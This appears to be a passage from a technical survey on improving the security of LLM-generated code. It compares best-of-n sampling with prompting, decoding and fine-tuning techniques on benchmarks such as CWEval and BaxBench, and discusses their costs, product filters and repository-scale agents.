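A method that calls the model four times may beat a single attempt because it has more chances to produce a good program, so it should also be compared with a simple method that makes four calls. Few studies do this. Kadam reviewed 628 papers on the quality of generated code and found that only 59% reported how much computing they used, and that baselines were seldom given as much computing as the new technique.

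The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion about a method. On BaxBench, Self-Refine raised Gemma 4 31B's combined rate from 33.0% for a single program to 35.0%, but it did worse than drawing four programs and choosing one, which raised the rate to 40.1%.

Kadam's best-of-*n* procedure works as follows:

1. Draw *n* programs at a fairly high temperature, so that they differ.
2. Discard those that fail the examples in the task description.
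3. Run Pylint, which checks Python code for errors and poor style, Bandit, and Safety, which looks for libraries with known vulnerabilities.
4. Return the program with the lowest weighted number of warnings.

The procedure never uses the hidden functional tests or any security test. Kadam compared it with nine other techniques on Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two Gemma 4 models. Six of the nine do not change the model: an instruction to improve a named quality such as security, planning before writing, repair using analyser warnings, Self-Refine, a separate reviewer, and retrieval of style guides and secure examples. In the main comparison, each could make up to four calls. Techniques that need only one call per program, such as the instruction, used the remaining calls to generate more programs and chose among them with the same ranking.

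The other three techniques train the model with LoRA, and Kadam applied them only to the Gemma models:

- **SFT** uses solutions that pass the tests and have no warnings.
- **DPO** uses pairs of solutions that both pass the tests and prefers the one with fewer warnings.
- **RL** uses GRPO, with a reward for passing the tests and having no warnings.

The trained models also generated four programs and used the same ranking, so the comparison tests what training adds to best-of-4. The budget does not include training compute.

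### What training added to best-of-4

The table gives combined rates on CWEval and BaxBench, which test programs by attacking them. "Flagged" is the share of programs with at least one security warning on the 470 Python tasks from the original FDSP study; lower is better.

| Method | 31B, CWEval | 31B, BaxBench | 31B, flagged | 26B, CWEval | 26B, BaxBench | 26B, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
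| Single program | 49.5% | 33.0% | 44.8% | 47.3% | 30.2% | 48.7% |
| Best-of-4 | 55.4% | 40.1% | 35.6% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 38.3% |
| Repair using analyser warnings | 56.3% | 38.4% | 15.4% | 52.7% | 36.3% | 16.5% |
| SFT and best-of-4 | 53.7% | 36.7% | 32.1% | 55.8% | 37.6% | 30.8% |
| DPO and best-of-4 | 54.8% | 39.4% | 28.5% | 56.4% | 35.9% | 29.9% |
| RL and best-of-4 | 56.2% | 38.2% | 27.7% | 53.2% | 38.5% | 28.9% |
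| 95% interval for a difference from best-of-4 | ±7.4 | ±3.8 | ±2.9 | ±8.3 | ±3.9 | ±4.0 |

Kadam ran every configuration three times and estimated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks. A difference smaller than the interval may only reflect which tasks the benchmark contains. By this standard, none of the trained models beat best-of-4 on CWEval or BaxBench. None of the six other techniques beat it on any of the four models either, and planning was significantly worse on BaxBench for all four. Best-of-4 significantly beat a single program on BaxBench for both Gemma models, but not on CWEval.

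All three kinds of training significantly reduced the share of flagged programs, probably because the same analysers were used to choose the training data or set the reward. SonarQube, which counted the warnings, includes reports from those analysers, so the models were tested partly on what they had been trained to satisfy. Training can push the count below that of best-of-4 because it makes programs without warnings more common among the four samples, while ranking is limited to what the original model writes.

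CWEval and BaxBench also count flaws for which the analysers have no rule. If the correct and vulnerable versions of a program get the same warnings from the analysers, SFT may copy either one, DPO gets no preference between them, and RL rewards them equally. The 470 tasks also have no functional tests to catch deleted features. The analysers flagged less than half as many programs from the repair loop as from best-of-4, but the two methods had about the same combined rates for function and security.

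Training may also have weakened the larger model's general programming ability. With best-of-4, its trained versions solved 85% to 88% of HumanEval+ exercises, compared with 96% for a single program from the original model. But no such loss appeared on programming contests held after the model's training data ended. The original model may have done better on HumanEval+ because it had seen some of the exercises during training, or its score may have been so near the maximum that almost any change would lower it.

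### Results with one call

Many coding tools generate only one program per request, and a comparison at four calls can miss a benefit of training there. Kadam also tested other budgets. These are Gemma 4 31B's combined rates on CWEval, with the same ranking wherever there was more than one program to choose from:

| Programs drawn | Original model | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% | 59.6% | 56.2% | 63.2% |
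| 4 | 55.4% | 53.7% | 54.8% | 56.2% |
| 8 | 51.8% | 61.1% | 48.0% | 51.2% |
| 16 | 46.7% | 46.7% | 57.8% | 53.4% |

With one program per task, SFT raised the score by 10 percentage points and RL raised it by 14, both more than the ±7.4 interval. The RL-trained model scored higher with one program than the original model did with the best of four. These results are the best evidence in the study that training improves security, because CWEval's attacks were not used in training.

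The effect was much weaker on the 26B model, where the trained versions scored 47.4% to 54.2% with a single program and the original scored 47.3%. On the 31B model, an instruction alone raised the rate to 60.9%, about as much as training did. But the same instruction lowered Claude Opus 5.5's rate from 74.9% to 66.0%.

More draws did not reliably help the 31B model, and with 16 draws best-of-*n* scored lower than a single program. Kadam suggests that a larger pool more often contains a minimal program that passes the visible examples and has few warnings but fails the hidden tests, which is the problem with imperfect scores described in the section on rejection sampling. But for Claude Opus 5.5, best-of-16 raised the rate from 74.9% to 86.3%. Best-of-*n* is therefore a useful baseline, but beating it at one budget does not prove that a technique is good, so a comparison with a single program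 is still necessary.

### Sixty-six published techniques

The ten techniques in the main study are Kadam's own versions of general methods. A second experiment compared 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B. Of these, 29 target security and the rest target speed or readability. The security techniques include BRACE, SecureForge, PromSec, constrained decoding, SCS-Code, DuoSteer, SecCodePRM, SVEN, SafeCoder, PurpCode and SecCoderX. Each ran in its published configuration with at most 16 calls per task, and best-of-*n* used 4.2 calls on average.

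Of the 66 techniques, only CodeChain significantly beat best-of-*n* on the main measure of the quality it targets, in its case readability. Another 22 were significantly worse, and the remaining 43 did not differ significantly. Even if every technique were as good as best-of-*n*, about two would appear significantly better by chance (66 × 2.5% = 1.65), so CodeChain's result is weak evidence.

The security techniques often did better on warnings than on attacks. Of the 29 techniques, 23 had fewer warnings than best-of-*n* on CyberSecEval, but only 6 had a higher combined rate on CWEval, and none of those 6 differences was significant.

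For SVEN, SafeCoder and PurpCode, Kadam retrained Gemma with LoRA, using the original training data where it was available and the published recipe otherwise. None of the three significantly beat best-of-*n* on CWEval, though the intervals were about ±7 percentage points, so smaller gains remain possible. The comparison also disadvantages the trained models, which made about one call per task. Three of the ten training techniques beat best-of-2 on every measure of their target, but none did so against the usual best-of-*n*. These counts ignore the uncertainty in each result, but they show that the choice of baseline can change the ranking.

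By the same rough count, 51 of the 66 techniques outperformed a single program on every measure of their target, including all ten decoding techniques and seven of the ten that use training.

### Limits of the equal-budget results

A technique may still have an effect when its result falls within the interval. On CWEval, the difference between the RL-trained 31B model and best-of-4 could be anywhere from about −7 to +8 percentage points. BaxBench has more than three times as many tasks, which narrows the range to between about −6 and +2 points. A large benefit from adding this kind of RL to best-of-4 is therefore unlikely for that model.

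The evidence on training comes from only two base models, and the comparison of 66 techniques comes from one. Kadam tested the six other techniques on nine more models and found much the same pattern, but did not train those models. A method designed to fix the mistakes of a 7-billion-parameter model may help a newer and larger model less, and the results don't measure how the method would perform on the model it was built for.

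Some of the new implementations may also fall short of the originals. Kadam adapted public code for 43 of the techniques and rebuilt the other 23 from their papers. Kadam could check 52 of the 66 against a published result in its original setting, and 48 of those came within 5% of it. A method may still work less well when moved to Gemma. SVEN, for example, originally trained prefixes and left the model's weights unchanged.

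Counting calls only roughly equalises computation. A short review and a complete program each count as one call, although the program may need many more tokens. The repair loop, Self-Refine and the separate reviewer also stopped early, using about 60% of their allowed calls on average. Best-of-*n* used all of them, so it may have used more computation than the techniques it beat.

The most serious objection to the main study is that its training was not designed for security alone. Pylint's warnings mostly concern errors and style, and ordinary quality problems greatly outnumbered security ones. A single program from the 31B model had about 27 maintainability issues per thousand lines on one set of tasks and 4.5 security issues per thousand lines on another. DPO could therefore train the model towards a program with tidier variable names even if it was less secure than the alternative.

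Training with better security feedback might do more. In Le and colleagues' RL experiments, adding actual attacks to the reward worked much better than using a trained reward model alone. They did not compare this approach with best-of-*n* at the same budget, so it is unknown how much of the advantage would remain in that comparison.

The choice of model mattered more than any technique in the main study. With one call and no special method, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote working and secure code for 74.9% of CWEval tasks and 58.5% of BaxBench tasks. Gemma 4 31B's best results with four calls were 58.9% and 40.1%.

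## Data, cost and access: what each approach needs in practice

Most techniques reach similar combined rates at equal budgets, so the choice between them often depends on cost and on whether a team can change the model's weights. The table shows cost per request relative to writing one program with no safeguard.

| Approach | Labelled data | One-off cost | Cost per request | Access | If the base model changes | If a weakness is added |
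|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling, best-of-*n* | Only to test the checker | None | About 1.5 programs if two thirds pass; always 4 for best-of-4 | Black-box | Measure the checker's errors again | Test whether the checker detects it |
| Classifier filter | None for an existing analyser; thousands of functions for a trained one | None, or training the classifier | 1 program and a scan; more after a rejection | Black-box | Measure its errors again | Write a rule or add examples |
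| Analyser feedback | None | Writing a fix for each rule | 0.9–24× the tokens | Black-box | Test whether the model can apply the fixes | Write a rule and a fix |
| Decoding and steering | Constraints for each task, or 50 to 48,000 pairs | Small for steering; training a small model for co-decoding | About 1× the time for steering, 1.3–2.3× for co-decoding | White-box | Rebuild the directions, or find a small model with the same tokens | Add constraints or pairs |
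| SFT | 54 to 10,000 secure examples | A few passes over the examples | 1× | Weights or a training service | Train again on the same examples | Add examples and train again |
| Preference optimisation | 800 to 10,000 pairs | Making the pairs, then training | 1× | Weights or a training service | Train again, sometimes on new pairs | Add pairs and train again |
| RL | Thousands of requests and a way to score programs | Up to 1.2 million programs written and scored | 1× | Weights or a training service | Repeat the training | Add requests and check that the reward covers it |

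Some trained models cost more than 1× per request because they write a security analysis before the code, as PurpCode does.

### Delay, judging and labels

Users may wait much longer than the token counts suggest. Lunghi and colleagues found that their two methods for interrupting the model took 1.1 to 1.7 times as long as plain generation with Qwen2.5-72B. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, which writes a whole program in 1.2 to 3.0 seconds, Steering took 3.4 to 9.6 times as long. Running Semgrep after every line takes about the same time whichever model writes the code, so it slows a fast model proportionally more.

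Checks that require a neural network are slower still. *DeepGuard* adjusts the token probabilities once, after reading the request, and takes about 7 seconds to write 300 tokens. Updating the adjustment every 64 tokens added 39% to this time, and updating it at every token raised the total to 239 seconds. The paper also timed other methods on five models. It describes co-decoding with CoSec as two to three times slower than the plain model, but its measurements range from 1.3 to 2.3 times. Constrained decoding took at most 1.4 times as long as the plain model, but this test covered only 20 tokens, so it left out the time spent on whole programs that the method discards.

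Judging finished programs takes fairly little time or money. Rahman and colleagues computed audit pressure for 1,000 programs in 20 to 35 minutes on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, or 5 to 8 seconds for four drafts. Asking the same auditor a yes/no question takes about half as long. Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge cost $7.30 per 1,000 programs, or about 3 cents for four drafts.

Reliable labels require expert time. For the Last Secure Code Benchmark, Wu and colleagues started from published vulnerabilities that already had tests, but some of those tests only searched the source code for certain words, so a program could pass by including the words in a comment. Five security experts and an AI agent rewrote the tests. The experts also reviewed every task description, which took 20 to 45 minutes per vulnerability. At that rate, reviewing 1,000 vulnerabilities would take about 330 to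 750 hours, not counting the time to write the tests.

Data made for one model may not suit another. ProSec builds its preference pairs from the mistakes of the model it will train, so a new base model should have new pairs. Wu, Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on the pairs made for CodeLlama-7B. After training, the function score for secure programs on CWEval fell from 32.9% to 25.0% for Qwen, and from 19.0% to 13.6% for CodeLlama, which was trained on its own pairs. Using another model's pairs was therefore probably not the main problem.

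### When training becomes cheaper than drawing four programs

Training costs a fixed amount once, while best-of-4 costs extra on every request. If training costs *T*, and a request costs *c₄* with best-of-4 and *c₁* with the trained model, training becomes cheaper after

N = T / (c₄ − c₁) requests.

This example measures all costs in programs written, so *c₄* is 4, *c₁* is 1 and each request to the trained model saves 3. It rests on these assumptions:

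- The trained model's single program is as likely to be working and secure as the best of four from the original model.
- All programs have the same length, and choosing among four drafts costs nothing.
- Training on a program costs as much as writing three, because the backward pass that computes the update takes about twice the work of the forward pass.
- In RL, scoring a program costs as much as writing two, because the reward model reads it and writes an analysis.

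| Training | Work | Cost in programs | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on *DeepGuard*'s data | 1,606 programs, five passes | 24,000 | 8,000 requests |
| Preference optimisation (invented run) | 10,000 pairs, one pass, after writing ten drafts per pair | 160,000 | 53,000 requests |
| RL with SecCoderX's settings | 1.2 million programs written, scored and trained on | 7.2 million | 2.4 million requests |

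The RL figure comes from the training settings Wu, Du and colleagues report: 24,000 requests, ten programs for each and five passes. It is an upper limit, because they dropped requests if the original model had written fewer than five lines for them. However, it doesn't include training the reward model, which learned from 37,000 written analyses before its own round of RL.

A company with 50 programmers who each make 100 requests a day would recover the cost of SFT in two working days and the cost of preference optimisation in eleven. Recovering the cost of RL would take 480 working days, and the company would probably have moved to a newer base model by then. A provider that handles five million requests a day would recover the cost of the same RL run in half a day.

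Training is less attractive if two thirds of programs pass, because rejection sampling then needs only about 1.5 programs per request. The trained model saves 0.5 programs per request instead of the example's 3, so every break-even point is six times as high. Staff time also makes training less attractive, and it can cost more than computing. If a program costs 2 cents and GPT-5.6 Sol judges the drafts, best-of-4 adds about 9 cents per request. A training project that costs $20,000 in salaries and computing then needs about 225,000 requests to pay for itself.

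The assumption of equal security is plausible for some models but not all. In Kadam's tests on CWEval, every trained version of Gemma 4 31B scored at least as high with one program as the original did with best-of-4, but not every trained version of the 26B model did.

### Filters in products

GitHub added a vulnerability filter to Copilot in February 2023. The filter used a language model to imitate a static analyser, so it could check unfinished code for hard-coded passwords, SQL injection and unsafe file paths. When the filter blocked a suggestion, Copilot offered another, which is a form of rejection sampling. GitHub's announcement did not include a recall or false-positive rate. By late 2025, GitHub's coding agent also ran CodeQL on its own finished changes and searched them for exposed passwords and keys.

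Meta released CodeShield with its Llama 3 models in April 2024. This open-source filter scans generated code with text patterns and Semgrep rules. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, had measured 96% precision and 79% recall for the detector it uses. If 30% of programs are insecure, these figures imply a false-positive rate of about 1.4%, and the filter would lower the insecure share to 8%.

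That result is much better than the analysers' results in earlier sections, partly because the test favoured the detector. Meta had built the test prompts from insecure code that it found with the same rules, so most of the flaws were kinds that the rules cover. RiskyPy favours Semgrep and Bandit in the same way.

CodeShield is now part of LlamaFirewall, Meta's set of safeguards for AI agents. Its first scan takes about 60 milliseconds and is enough for roughly 90% of cases. The rest get a second scan, which takes about 300 milliseconds. A filter this fast is worth running for the simple flaws it catches, but code that passes may still be insecure.

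### Calling a closed model through an API

A team that calls a closed model can start with a security instruction, which costs almost nothing. Wu and colleagues repeated all 450 tasks of the Last Secure Code Benchmark with one added sentence asking for code that works and is "free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The table shows combined rates:

| Agent | No reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
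| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

The share of working programs changed by at most about 3 percentage points. The reminder hardly helped when a server had to withhold certain data or refuse to contact certain addresses. An agent cannot guess such rules, so the team should write them into the request. The team should also test the instruction on its own tasks, because in Kadam's study a security instruction lowered Claude Opus 5.5's combined rate on CWEval.

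Sampling more programs from the same strong model may add little. On 80 short tasks, Rahman and colleagues found that only 6% of the working programs by Claude Opus 5 and 8% of those by GPT-5.6 Sol were insecure. When one program was insecure, the model's other attempts at the same task were usually insecure too.

A second model may help more. In Wu and colleagues' main test, the six agents together secured 198 of the 450 tasks, counting every task that at least one of them secured, while the best single agent secured 113. Part of this gain comes from having six attempts instead of one, and a team would still have to recognise which attempt was secure.

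A judge is more useful for ranking drafts than for approving a single program. The best combination that Rahman and colleagues tried, audit pressure with static analysers, caught 37% of the insecure programs at a false-positive rate of 12%. By the filter formula, this would lower an insecure share of 30% to only 23%. The same score can also show a human reviewer where to look, because it ranked the vulnerable statement among the top three in 85% of insecure programs. The auditor can run on the team's own computer, since it reads only the finished code.

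Some providers also let customers fine-tune closed models, though not necessarily the newest. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only prompted GPT-5. A team should check that its fine-tuned model beats the provider's latest model when the latest model is given a good instruction.

### Hosting an open-weight model

A team with its own copy of a model can use all of these methods and can also change how the model generates code. Steering requires the fewest resources to try, because it needs only a small set of example pairs and barely slows the model. Constrained decoding suits narrow tasks where someone knows which function or check every program needs.

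Even a small team can afford fine-tuning if the examples already exist. *DeepGuard*, for example, trains LoRA matrices on SVEN's 803 public pairs. Its adjustment to token probabilities is separate from the trained weights, so a team can turn it off for ordinary programming, where it sometimes does harm. The team can also give the fine-tuned model security instructions, which usually helped in tests by Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues.

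When a small model writes the drafts, a larger one should usually judge them. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B picked a secure program in 50% of cases when it audited its own work, compared with 56% for random picks and 84% for the 32B auditor. Rahman and colleagues also tested selection without functional tests, which many teams lack. Among the chosen programs that worked, 87% were secure with the 32B auditor and 74% with random picks.

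Before building any of this, the team should compare its model with newer ones it can run, since the choice of model can matter more than any technique.

### Training a model from the start

Model developers can spread the cost of training over all their users, so RL is realistic for them. The reward has to be quick to compute as well as accurate. With SecCoderX's settings, the model writes 2,560 programs for every batch of requests. Wu, Du and colleagues considered tools such as CodeQL too slow at this scale, which is another reason they trained a reward model. A developer can combine such a model with actual attacks on the programs, as Le and colleagues did.

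The reminder experiment suggests a cheaper source of training data. GPT-5.6 Sol produced working and secure code almost twice as often when the request included a security reminder, so it already had much of the necessary knowledge. A developer could collect answers written with the reminder, keep those that pass functional and security tests, and train the model to give the same answers without the reminder. PurpCode's first training stage uses security hints in a similar way.

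Wu and colleagues, several of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models, suggest in the Last Secure Code Benchmark paper that agents' weak security may result from training that rewards passing tests. They recommend training agents to write code, test its security with tests of their own and then fix it. They also recommend that the training signal score how well an agent anticipates attacks. The paper does not describe how Alibaba trains Qwen.

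### From single functions to whole repositories

A draft costs much more when an agent works on a whole project. The average solution to a CWEval task has 10 lines, while the repository tasks of Wu and colleagues remove an average of 4,120 lines that the agent has to rewrite. The agent also spends tokens reading files, running commands and correcting errors. Four complete attempts may therefore be too expensive for routine use. RL also needs many complete attempts, so its cost rises in about the same proportion. It still breaks even after roughly the same number of requests, but the initial cost is much larger. SFT on short functions would remain cheap, but its benefit may not carry over to whole projects.

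Flaws can also involve several files. In 65 of the 150 vulnerabilities, the original repair changed more than one file, and as many as ten. For example, one file might read an address from a web request and another might fetch it, with each looking reasonable alone. A classifier that reads one function at a time will miss the connection. Most training data has the same limitation, and *DeepGuard* notes that its tests do not fully cover flaws that span files.

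Longer code also makes flaws harder to locate. Audit pressure ranked the vulnerable statement first in 98% of programs with three to six statements, but in only 29% of those with more than 35. Selection may still work on code written by agents. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments with two small agents, the auditor picked a secure program in 76% of cases, versus 57% for a random pick, though these agents worked on short tasks.

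Giving an agent more time does not solve the problem. Of the six agents in the study by Wu and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 took the fewest steps and produced secure solutions for the most tasks. Three others took about twice as many steps and produced fewer secure solutions. For most agents, secure solutions took about as many steps as insecure ones.

Extra work by an agent can still miss a security flaw. In one attempt, Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a Java class that imports archives of YAML files. It read 11 other files, wrote 207 lines, compiled the project and expanded its own test script from 27 checks to 33 after fixing an error with damaged archives. The class passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it used a YAML loader that lets a file create arbitrary Java objects. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe loader for the same task.
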